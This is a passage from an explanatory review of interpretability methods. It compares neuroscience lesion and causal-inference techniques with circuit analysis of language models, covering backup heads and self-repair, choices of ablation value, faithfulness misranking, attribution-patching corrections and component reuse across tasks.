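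The method requires the timing of A's last spike to be unrelated to C's activity, apart from A's own influence on C. Background activity that reaches both neurons breaks that assumption, and in the three-neuron network the estimated influence of A on C was slightly negative. Subtracting C's firing just before the response, a correction called difference in differences, brought the estimate close to zero.

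A later set of simulations covered 480 larger networks, with five neurons stimulated in each. Error was the average absolute difference between the estimated and true change in a neuron's chance of firing. For excitatory links, the combined method had significantly lower error than every alternative. For inhibitory links, ordinary regression with the same subtraction did better.

The combined method also needs a lot of data. Its error levelled off only after about a million flashes, which would take around 14 hours at the simulation's average of one every 50 milliseconds. The error also grew as the light reached a larger share of the neurons. Lepperød and colleagues therefore recommend the method for small or sparse networks, or for experiments that stimulate only a few cells. They knew of no suitable recordings from real neurons with a known answer to test it on.

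Their results also show that a lower average error can be misleading. As shared background input increased, the average error of cross-correlation fell because its estimates all shrank towards zero. Cross-correlation was still worse than the instrumental-variable method at distinguishing real links from absent ones.

*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* uses stimulation as the instrumental variable in a simulation of a whole fly brain. Regression gave biased estimates. The instrumental-variable estimates approached the true values with more data, but very slowly, because each neuron has so many possible targets. Using the fly's wiring diagram as an initial guess can make the method orders of magnitude more efficient if the diagram is a good guide. If it isn't, the estimates will still be right with enough data.

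Interpretability researchers can set one component's output exactly and leave the others in its layer unchanged, so they don't need an instrument to isolate it. The difficulty is that later layers then respond to the change.

### Removing a component that has a backup

Suppose an attention head adds 3 units to the logit of the correct answer. A backup head in a later layer adds nothing while the first head is working, but adds 2 units when the first head is ablated. The ablation therefore lowers the logit by 1, from 3 to 2.

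The head's direct effect is 3, which is how much the logit would fall if the head were removed and every other component kept its original output. Its total effect is only 1, because the rest of the model responds to the removal and makes up for 2 of the loss. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. A researcher who kept only components with a total effect above 2 would discard this head, even though it supplies the whole answer.

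Patching only the edge from the head to the output would give 3, because the backup would still receive the head's normal signal and stay off. Cutting the edge from the head to the backup would switch on the backup while the head was still working, and raise the logit to 5.

Redundancy can hide a component completely. Suppose either of two components can produce the full 3 units alone, and having both adds nothing. Removing either one leaves the logit at 3, so a method that tests each component separately will score both at zero. A method that removes components one after another, as ACDC does with edges, will remove whichever it tests first and keep the other, so the circuit it returns will include only one of the two.

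Testing components in pairs would find both, but GPT-2 small's 156 components make 12,090 pairs, and the test would still miss them if a third component were also redundant. Starting with every component corrupted and restoring one at a time takes fewer tests. Restoring either of the two brings back all 3 units, so this method finds both. But it misses components that work only together, because restoring one of them has no effect.

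Some brain areas can also compensate for the loss of another. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques, describes two areas that can each trigger eye movements in monkeys, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Permanent loss of one causes only a temporary problem, while loss of both causes a lasting one. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice preparing to make a movement after a delay. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to its normal course, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the delay ended. This suggests that either side could restore the other.

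### Self-repair in language models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport a named person played. For each prompt, they ablated each layer in turn by replacing its activations with those from other prompts, and compared the layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's preferred answer.

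If ablating a layer also damages later layers that rely on its output, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect. For most layers, the total effect was smaller, partly because a later attention layer increased its contribution, a response the team named the Hydra effect. In addition, some late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the leading answer lowered it less once an earlier layer had stopped promoting it.

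In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer with a direct effect of 3 would therefore have a total effect of about 0.9, close to the value in the backup example above. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the response.

Earlier researchers had found backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, caused them. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because their model was trained without dropout.

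*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) looked for the cause and concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single mechanism. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes this study as the most systematic up to that point. Part of the self-repair came from a few MLP neurons that oppose an earlier head and do so less when that head is removed. Another part came from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. If removing a head shrinks that size from 10 to 9, every remaining contribution grows by about 11%, even though no other component has changed its output.

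*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies a known backup head in GPT-2 small on the task of naming indirect objects. The head raised the logit difference by only 0.07 in the intact model, but by 0.21 after the main heads for the task were ablated, while the effect of a randomly chosen head stayed near zero. The backup head was also recognisable without any ablation, because it already attended strongly to the correct name.

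Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like repair is already happening before the ablation. They tested how well four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The team changed the signal from these core neurons in steps instead of simply removing it, and called each setting a dose, $\lambda$. A dose of 1 is the normal signal, −1 is the signal for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between them.

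If a backup switches on only when the signal fails, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. Instead, contributions changed along nearly straight lines,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where "own" is the unit's contribution at the midpoint and $\gamma$ is its response to the core signal. The team examined 81 later units, mostly chosen because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and 68 had a reliable slope. Of these, 52 were counterweights, with a negative $\gamma$. For example, a counterweight with an own value of 0 and a $\gamma$ of −1 contributes −1 in the intact model and 0 when the core signal is neutral. The output gains 1 unit, but only because a force that had always opposed the answer has gone.

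The lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of a unit's range. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses the team checked, which suggests a smaller role than in the 2024 account. These results are strong for one true-or-false task, but they are weaker evidence about models writing longer text. The team also notes that other smooth curves might fit as well as a line.

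The backup head's contribution in GPT-2 small rose from 0.07 to 0.21, which fits either account because two measurements can't distinguish a switch from a linear response. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) gives a more detailed sequence for Pythia-410M, in which ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text were removed one at a time. As more were removed, the backup heads responded more strongly, and other heads that normally suppress the retrieved answer almost stopped doing so. This gradual change looks more like a standing influence than a single switch.

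The same experiment shows why patching one edge may not be enough to reveal a backup. When the researchers removed the retrieval heads' signal only from the direct inputs to the backup heads, the backups did not respond as they had to full ablation, so they must have been reacting at least partly to changes arriving through other components.

A circuit that describes normal behaviour can leave out a backup that is silent in the intact model, but it must include a counterweight, because counterweights are active all the time.

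### The choice of replacement value

An ablation has to replace a component's output with some other value. Suppose a component outputs 10 on the clean prompt, 9 on the corrupted one and 9.2 on average, and each unit of output adds one unit to the logit. Replacing the clean output with zero lowers the logit by 10, while replacing it with the corrupted value lowers the logit by 1, and replacing it with the average lowers it by 0.8.

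Zero ablation also removes what the component adds on every prompt, while substituting its value from a corrupted prompt keeps that constant contribution. This is probably why ACDC recovered the circuits of the compiled models only when it used zero ablation. But on InterpBench, zero ablation can make components outside the circuit look important, because training allows those components to add a constant.

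Ahmad and colleagues show that the same replacement can also be mild for one prompt and extreme for another. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 0 on the matching false one. The midpoint is 2, so setting the neuron to zero gives it its value on the false statement, a dose of −1. In another pair, the activations are 4 and 3. The midpoint is 3.5, and zero is seven times as far from it as 3 is, a dose of −7. Later components may never receive such an input in normal use. Replacing the activation with an average over many prompts causes a milder form of this problem, because the average needn't fall at the midpoint of each pair.

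As mentioned earlier, Zhang and Nanda showed in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2024) that patching results vary with the corrupted prompt and the score. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that faithfulness scores also change with the type of ablation. These variations are more serious when they change which circuit scores highest, because researchers could still use the scores to choose between circuits if every score rose or fell together.

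### Ranking circuits of equal size

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in October 2026. Researchers score a circuit by replacing the signals outside it, but the components inside still receive some of those replacements and compute with them. The paper calls this change in their surroundings context distortion, and it could mislead researchers. For example, if a researcher destroyed Nif to test whether HVC can time the song without it, the hypothesis would seem to fail on the first day and pass on the second.

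The team used 14 tasks. Four involved small pretrained models with circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand, and ten came from InterpBench. They compared only circuits of the same size, and gave each circuit two scores:

- $F$ is its faithfulness on 100 validation prompts. It is the negative of the average KL divergence from the full model, so higher is better.
- $Q$ is the share of answers on 100 separate test prompts that match the full model's. For the Greater-Than task, which asks for the end year of a war or similar event, it is the share of answers later than the start year.

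If $B$ is the circuit with the better behaviour and $W$ the one with the worse, faithfulness misranks the pair when

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{and}\quad F(W) > F(B)$$

Some misranking would occur even without context distortion, because the two scores measure different things. Suppose the full model always gives "Anna" a probability of 0.9 and "Peter" 0.1. Circuit B always gives "Anna" 0.6, so all its answers match the model's, but its KL divergence is 0.23. Circuit W reproduces the model's probabilities exactly on nine prompts out of ten but gives "Anna" only 0.4 on the tenth. Its answers match on 90% of prompts, and its average divergence is 0.055. W therefore ranks higher on faithfulness, which is reasonable if the whole distribution matters.

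In the first experiment, the team altered known circuits instead of running a discovery algorithm. They replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of the components in each circuit with components from outside it, then compared the resulting circuits in pairs. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, a method called resampling, ranking by faithfulness put 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs in the wrong order in the pretrained models and 0.7% to 16.3% in InterpBench.

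Changing only the replacement could make the ranking much worse. On Greater-Than, the share of misranked pairs rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zeros, close to the 50% expected by chance. In those misranked pairs, the circuit ranked higher by faithfulness had a $Q$ 25.5 percentage points lower on average. But zeros weren't always the worst choice. In comparisons between edited circuits and the hand-found circuit for naming indirect objects, faithfulness misranked 33.9% of pairs with averages and 3.9% with zeros.

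In the second experiment, the team ran each discovery method 30 times per task and compared the distinct circuits that method returned with one another. The table gives the results for the four tasks in pretrained models. The last column is the average loss in $Q$ among the pairs that faithfulness with resampling misranked.

| Method | Misranked, resampling | Misranked, averages | Misranked, zeros | Loss in $Q$, percentage points |
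|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 |
| Subnetwork Probing on edges | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 |

With resampling, selecting by faithfulness gave the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, but that circuit was usually only slightly worse. EAP-IG had the highest rate, probably because its circuits were nearly equal, averaging 99.7% on Greater-Than. Picking the wrong one of two such circuits would make almost no difference in behaviour, although the two could still give different explanations of how the model works.

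Two other common scores, based on differences in logits and in probabilities, misranked circuits at similar rates. In 8.5% of the comparisons among these discovered circuits, counting all three types of replacement, all three scores rated the circuit with the lower $Q$ as better, so agreement between scores is weak evidence that a ranking is right.

### Restoring the intact signals

To test whether context distortion caused the wrong rankings, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs from the second experiment. The circuits in each pair differed in $Q$ by at least half a percentage point, and the misranking also appeared on the test prompts. Without changing either circuit, they restored some of the signals that the intact model would have supplied from outside the circuits. They tried ten random selections at each of five levels, from 80% of the receiving components down to 5%. A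 selection counted as a repair only if it reversed the ranking on both the validation and test prompts.

This worked in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that had used resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% was enough, typically the inputs to a single component. A few outside signals can therefore determine which circuit looks better. These signals may carry information the task needs, or they may be permissive, like Nif, and only keep the circuit in its normal working range.

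The result shows that the replaced signals contributed to these wrong rankings. It doesn't show that they cause 96% of misrankings in general, because the team selected the cases and allowed up to 50 attempts at each. Restored signals can also perform part of the computation that the circuit is supposed to perform, so the team presents restoration as a diagnosis, not a new way to score circuits. Applying the same restorations to correctly ranked pairs would show how often they make a correct ranking wrong.

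Context distortion can affect $Q$ too, because the team measured it with resampling. The "better" circuit is the one that gives the model's answers when its surroundings come from other prompts. The sharp rise on Greater-Than shows that zeros and resampling lead to different judgments about which circuits are good, but it can't by itself show that resampling is right.

On most tasks, $Q$ seems a sensible standard. The known InterpBench circuits scored between 97% and 100%, the hand-found circuit for indirect objects scored 99%, and replacing more of each circuit generally lowered its score. But the published circuit for completing Python documentation scored only 34%. Either that circuit is missing something important, or it works in the intact model and fails when the rest of the model changes, and $Q$ can't distinguish the two. A circuit with a high $Q$ may also reach the model's answers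 in a different way than the model does.

### When a gradient misjudges the effect

Attribution patching adds another error, because it estimates the effect of a patch without carrying it out. Suppose $M(a)$ is the output score when a component has activation $a$, and a patch would change that activation by $\delta$. The true effect is

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a) = \nabla M\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\delta + \text{remainder}$$

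Here $\nabla M$ is the gradient, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, so it is accurate only if the output responds almost linearly to the patch.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, June 2026) proposed adding the second term, which can be calculated with one extra backward pass, without building the whole matrix. The remainder grows with the cube of the patch's size, so the correction can overshoot when the patch is large. To fix this, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into several smaller steps, correct each one and add up the results.

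The following figures show how this works for a simple curve that levels off, $M(a) = 1 - e^{-a}$, starting from $a = 0$.

| Size of patch | True effect | Gradient only | One correction | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3.00 | −1.50 | 0.88 |

A single correction improves the estimate for the smaller patch. For the larger patch, it increases the error and reverses the sign, while five steps come close to the right answer.

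Earlier corrections used only the curvature at the component that the researcher patches. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error in the estimates comes from how the rest of the network responds. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the local value made them worse than leaving them uncorrected.

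The method was tested on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, using real activation patching as the standard. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Here, integrated gradients is computed separately for each component, using ten points along the patch.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients |
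|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Not run |

The correction works well for indirect objects in most models, but a single step more than doubles the error in Pythia-410M, where the patches were too large. On factual questions, no method brought the error below about 32% in any of the five models tested. With equal computation, five steps did significantly better than integrated gradients on two of nine tasks and about the same on the other seven. Zhang and Wang consider integrated gradients impractical for the largest models because each task would take about 25 days on one graphics processor. But by their count,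 five corrected steps need as many backward passes as ten-point integrated gradients, so the saving in computation comes mainly from using a single step.

Researchers can also use the second term to flag estimates that may be unreliable. The size of the second term divided by the size of the first gives a reliability score, which is 0.5 for the smaller patch in the toy example. In Pythia-410M, flagging scores above 0.3 identified 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were wrong by that much. The score is therefore more useful for choosing which components to recheck than for rejecting estimates.

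Better estimates can change which components a researcher finds. One head in GPT-2's circuit for indirect objects ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th. With the circuit's size fixed at 20 heads, the corrected ranking recovered all 20, up from 19. On the Greater-Than task, using five steps raised the overlap with the five most important heads from 70% to 83%.

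Even a perfect correction would only reproduce the result of activation patching. For the head that supplies 3 units and has a backup that supplies 2, the correction would give an effect of 1 unit.

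## Parts that matter to a task without being specific to it

Accurately measuring what happens when a component fails shows how much a behaviour depends on that component, but not what the component does or whether many other behaviours depend on it in the same way. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely.

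### Breaking a processor one transistor at a time

The machine was the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the wiring of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulation of the chip to run games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's behaviours.

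In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in a simulated processor, one at a time, by forcing it to stay on. They then checked whether the processor got far enough to draw the first frame of each video game.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

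Disabling any one of 186 transistors stopped only one game, but each of them helps with a simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, that any program can use. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to find a "Donkey Kong transistor" responsible for that game. A researcher who saw the same pattern in a brain might make this mistake.

Recording the transistors was also misleading. For each transistor, Jonas and Kording drew a tuning curve, which plots how often it switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the five they examined had no direct part in setting it. This is probably because brightness and the transistors' activity both depended on the stage of the game.

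They then averaged the activity within five areas of the chip, to imitate recordings from brain regions, and used Granger causality to look for links between them. The analysis correctly found that the registers, which hold data, affect the accumulator, which stores the results of calculations. It also found that the decoder, which turns instructions into control signals, affects the status bits. But in Donkey Kong it returned a false link between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

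### Why three games are too few

The lesion results are accurate. The error is to assume that showing a game needs a part also shows what the part does in that game. Donkey Kong may be the only one of the three games that needs a certain operation to start, even though thousands of other programs also need it.

Suppose a fraction $p$ of all programs need a general-purpose transistor in order to start, and a researcher tests $n$ programs chosen at random. The chance that exactly one of them fails without the transistor is

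$$np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

If half of all programs need a transistor, it will look specific to one program 37.5% of the time in a test of three programs, but only about 1% in a test of ten. If a tenth of all programs need it, the chance rises from 24% with three programs to 39% with ten, and becomes negligible only with many more. A rarely used general part can therefore look specialised even in a fairly large test.

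The 1,560 transistors that stopped every game when disabled are easier to recognise as general machinery, but the test doesn't show what they do, since cutting the power would also have stopped every game.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) describe a stricter test, double dissociation, in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*. It requires one lesion that impairs behaviour X but not Y, and another that impairs Y but not X. Neuroscientists usually conclude from such a result that the two lesioned regions contribute separately to the two behaviours. But a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong and another whose removal stops only Space Invaders would also pass the test, although neither is specialised for a game.

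Fakhar and Hilgetag followed up the microprocessor study with a small artificial neural network evolved to play Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. Removing one neuron, along with all 11 of its connections, barely changed the score, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. When the team removed elements in many combinations and averaged each one's contribution, the same neuron ranked first. Removing parts in combination can therefore correct a ranking based on removing them one at a time. But the team tested only one game, so the corrected ranking doesn't show whether the neuron matters only to Space Invaders.

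### Whether a processor is a fair test

Jonas and Kording accept that brains are noisier and more redundant than processors, and that a neuron typically has far more inputs than a transistor. They advise scepticism about generalising from one to the other, but point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. It has one type of transistor and no randomness, and a researcher can record or alter any part of it. If a method fails on the chip, its users need a reason to expect better results from a brain.

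One possible reason is that brain areas are more specialised than transistors, so damaging one would reveal more about its function. Jonas and Kording raise this possibility when discussing tuning curves, but warn that the specialisation may be an illusion, because close studies of single areas have found very varied responses.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" concedes that its lesions could have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation instead of starting a game, which uses many operations at once. It adds that neuroscientists have the same problem, since it is extremely difficult to find a behaviour that requires only one aspect of the brain. The study is therefore strong evidence against inferring a part's function from its effect on a few complex behaviours, but weaker evidence against lesion studies in general.

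Artificial neural networks may be a better test system than a processor. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, points out that the units in these networks combine many weighted inputs, as neurons do, and that training, rather than an engineer, determines how the networks solve a task. The networks must meet the assumptions of the method being tested, but they don't have to work like a brain. Lindsay and Bau developed this argument in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023), which calls for testing neuroscience methods by applying them to artificial networks.

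NetSim and InterpBench test methods against known answers, but Lindsay sees an advantage in not knowing the answer. Researchers who know it may steer their analysis towards it, and simple test data may favour methods that find only simple mechanisms. Lindsay suggests using a method to form a hypothesis about a trained network, then testing it with a new experiment on that network. This avoids unrealistic test circuits, but it depends on choosing the right experiment. If the experiment is another ablation, it may only confirm that a part matters to the task.

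Experiments on artificial networks have cast doubt on the neuroscience habit of judging a unit's importance by its selectivity, meaning how much more it responds to some inputs than to others. Lindsay cites several studies in which selectivity was a poor guide to importance. In some of them, strong selectivity went with worse performance.

### Components that serve several tasks

A language model uses the same weights for every task, so a component in one task's circuit may well appear in another's. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. One was to name indirect objects, and the other was to name the colour of one of three differently coloured objects described in the prompt.

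The two circuits share 25 of their 32 attention heads. In both, early heads detect a repeated word, and late "mover" heads copy the answer from the prompt to the output. The circuits differ mainly in how they guide the mover heads. Three "inhibition" heads signal which name to avoid in the indirect-object task, while three "content gatherer" heads signal which object the question is about in the colour task.

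Not all tasks overlap this much. Of 18 components the model used for the Greater-Than task, only three were also in the indirect-object circuit and four in the colour circuit. Merullo and colleagues looked only for attention heads in their two main tasks, so the 78% overlap between those tasks excludes any MLP blocks they share.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) included MLP blocks and found much broader sharing. They tested five models on six tasks, ranging from addition and indirect objects to science questions. For each prompt, they selected the top 10% of components, then defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of its prompts. They ablated each circuit by setting it to zero and measured accuracy on all six tasks.

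The specificity gap is the loss of accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit minus the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits. For example, losses of 60 and 58 percentage points give a gap of 2 points. The table also gives consistency, which is the median share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Relevance patching is a variant of attribution patching that replaces the gradient with a different backward signal.

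| Units | Discovery method | Specificity gap, percentage points | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 5.4 | 78.4% |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 3.9% |
| Single MLP neurons | Relevance patching | 26.8 | 4.5% |

When EAP-IG was used to find circuits of whole components, ablating another task's circuit harmed performance almost as much as ablating the task's own. Ablating a random set of the same size and type did less harm on most tasks, so the selected components mattered, but their importance was mostly not specific to one task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Circuits of single neurons were far more task-specific, but the neurons varied so much between prompts that those shared across prompts were only a small part of what the model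 used.

A small gap doesn't always mean that two circuits do the same thing. If ablating either one reduces accuracy from 90% to zero, the gap is zero no matter how different the circuits are, and ablating many MLP blocks can cause a drop that large. Addition was also an exception to the general pattern, because ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

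The discovery method also made a surprisingly large difference. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

Other work suggests that sharing is common but not universal. *Weight Patching* (2026) found limited overlap between the most important heads and neurons for six instruction-following tasks, and restoring the neurons found for one task usually helped that task most. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), an average of 73% of a task's heads were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples, while unrelated tasks often used different heads. However, different heads don't guarantee separate mechanisms.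 In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), which studied models' tendency to reuse material from the prompt, searches on different types of relation returned different sets of heads with a strong common core.

### How the contrasting prompt selects components

Patching compares two prompts, and the choice of the second prompt affects how much a circuit includes general components. Suppose a general component adds 5 to the output score on any well-formed question, and a task component adds 2 when the answer is "Anna" and subtracts 2 when it is "Peter". Neither adds anything on unrelated text. If the first prompt's answer is "Anna" and the second's is "Peter", replacing each component's contribution with its value on the second prompt lowers the score by 0 for the general component and 4 for the task component. If the second prompt is unrelated text, the score drops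 by 5 and 2 respectively.

| Component | Contrast with a matching "Peter" question | Contrast with unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| General | 0 | 5 |
| Task | 4 | 2 |

The matching question hides the general component, while the unrelated text makes it look more important than the task component.

For this reason, researchers usually make the smallest change to the prompt that alters the answer. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* builds its corrupted prompts this way, keeping the template and the number of tokens the same. This method comes close to the experiment Jonas and Kording wished for, in which the behaviour isolates one operation. But the resulting circuit explains only why the model gives one answer instead of the other.

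Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend small prompt changes for exploring what a component tracks. To confirm a whole circuit, they recommend varying everything the circuit is supposed to handle. In the indirect-object task, that means changing all the names instead of only the repeated one.

*CircuitSteer* (2026) shows how much the choice of contrasting prompts can matter by changing them while keeping the target prompts fixed, using features from Gemma-2-2B. In a task involving toxic text, switching the contrasting prompts to general web text changed nearly all the edges, leaving an overlap of 0.07. The two circuits still produced similar steering directions and similar changes in the model's behaviour. In a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, using general text made discovery fail completely. The target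 prompts were multiple-choice questions and the general text was not, so the method couldn't separate features for sycophancy from features for the format.

The type of corruption can affect which components appear important, even when the same words are corrupted. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda compared adding random noise with substituting similar tokens in questions about facts. Noise produced a clear peak in the importance of MLP blocks around layer 16, but substitution did not. This may be because noise also removes information that similar subjects share.

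The choice of corruption sometimes has a milder effect. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four ways of corrupting the input to a model of protein sequences and concluded that the choice affected the circuit's size more than the mechanism the circuit revealed.

Even a well-matched contrast can select components that also serve other tasks. Li and Subramani also used minimal changes between prompts, yet their circuits consisted largely of MLP blocks shared across tasks. A block can enter a circuit because a small part of its output differs between the prompts. Setting the block's output to zero removes everything it does, including what it contributes to other tasks. Li and Subramani's conclusions didn't change when they used averages instead of zeros, but an average also replaces the block's whole output.

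### What it takes to show a role

Li and Subramani criticise earlier studies, including the one by Merullo and colleagues, for treating shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. A component that every task needs would appear in the circuits for any two tasks, even if the tasks had nothing else in common.

Hu and colleagues distinguish three claims that researchers often treat as one. Causal relevance means that changing a component changes the behaviour. Causal role is the operation that the component performs, and organisation is how the roles depend on one another. The same ablation result may be consistent with several roles.

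To establish a part's role, they recommend stating the proposed operation and predicting which later quantities an intervention will change, in which direction, and which it will leave alone. For example, someone who suspects that a group of transistors adds two binary digits could set both inputs to 1 and check for a sum of 0 and a carry of 1, then try the other three combinations. A researcher who proposes that the group exists to run Donkey Kong has no such predictions to test.

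Merullo and colleagues tested whether the model relies on its content gatherer heads to identify which object the question is about. If it does, blocking those heads from attending to the question should leave it guessing among the three colours. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to the one in three expected from guessing. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

A second test changed the three inhibition heads, which were active in the colour task but gave no useful signal. The team forced these heads and a "negative mover" head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to, to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, compared with 81.5% when the team changed only the inhibition heads. The 93.7% figure is limited evidence because the team used the correct answers to decide where the heads should attend, and the negative mover would lower the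 wrong answers' scores directly. The effect on later heads is better evidence. As expected from the indirect-object circuit, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

These results are much stronger evidence of a shared role than the 78% overlap is. They also show that the inhibition heads can guide the mover heads in both tasks.

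A component's role may depend on the task. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B prompts containing three numbered facts and an instruction to report on the first or the second. Without changing the prompt, they then added a vector representing the difference between the two instructions to the models' early activations. On all 512 prompts where the facts required different answers, each model switched to the answer for the other fact.

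Later heads switched too. In Gemma, the share of one head's response that came from the second fact rose by 97 percentage points while the written instruction still specified the first. This head is better described as responding to whichever fact the task requires, though a researcher who had tested only one instruction might have concluded that it reads the first fact.

That head also shows the difference between what a component responds to and how much it matters. When the team restored the head's original output but left the early change in place, this reversed only 1.6% of the shift in the answer. Most of the other late heads had changed in a similar way, so no single head was likely to control the answer.

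The strength of the connections between components can also change with the task. In another model, Falcon-H1-1.5B, the facts in the prompt stayed the same, but one head's influence on a later head more than doubled when the question changed from whether a two-step path existed to whether a direct link existed. A diagram of these connections drawn from one task may therefore show the wrong strengths for another.

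An attention head may play the same role in two tasks even if it is among the most important heads in only one. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on the output in each of their two tasks. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in the bigger GPT-2 XL. But of the top ten heads for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 XL, four acted as mover heads in both tasks and a fifth acted as a negative mover in both. This preliminary check covered only the last step of the circuit, so it doesn't show whether heads in the earlier steps also kept their roles.

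## Several circuits that fit, and circuits found in random networks

More than one circuit in the same network can pass every test described so far, so a researcher who finds one has to look for others that also pass. A separate problem is that a discovery method can return a convincing circuit from a network that has learned nothing. To detect this, the researcher has to run the method on random networks.

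The first problem is non-identifiability. Sachdeva and colleagues' models of neural tuning had a similar problem, because two different sets of parameters fitted the same recordings equally well.

### One rhythm, many circuits

In 2004, Prinz, Bucher and Marder studied the circuit in which PD, LP and PY fire in turn. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron model, each with a different combination of synaptic strengths and neuron properties. Very different combinations produced almost indistinguishable rhythms, so a model fitted to a recording could reproduce the rhythm and still have the wrong synaptic strengths.

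For a given animal, though, there is a right answer, because each synapse has a definite strength that a physiologist can measure by recording from inside the cells. In a transformer, if two sets of edges can each produce a behaviour, checking the weights won't rule out either, and it isn't obvious that one of them has to be wrong.

### A simulated zebrafish

Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, tested whether a model that predicts neural activity well also has the right connections. They used a simulated zebrafish larva that turns and swims to follow moving stripes. The circuit they tried to recover has 36 units in three layers. Motion signals from the eyes drive the first layer, which drives the second, which drives the command neurons for swimming and turning.

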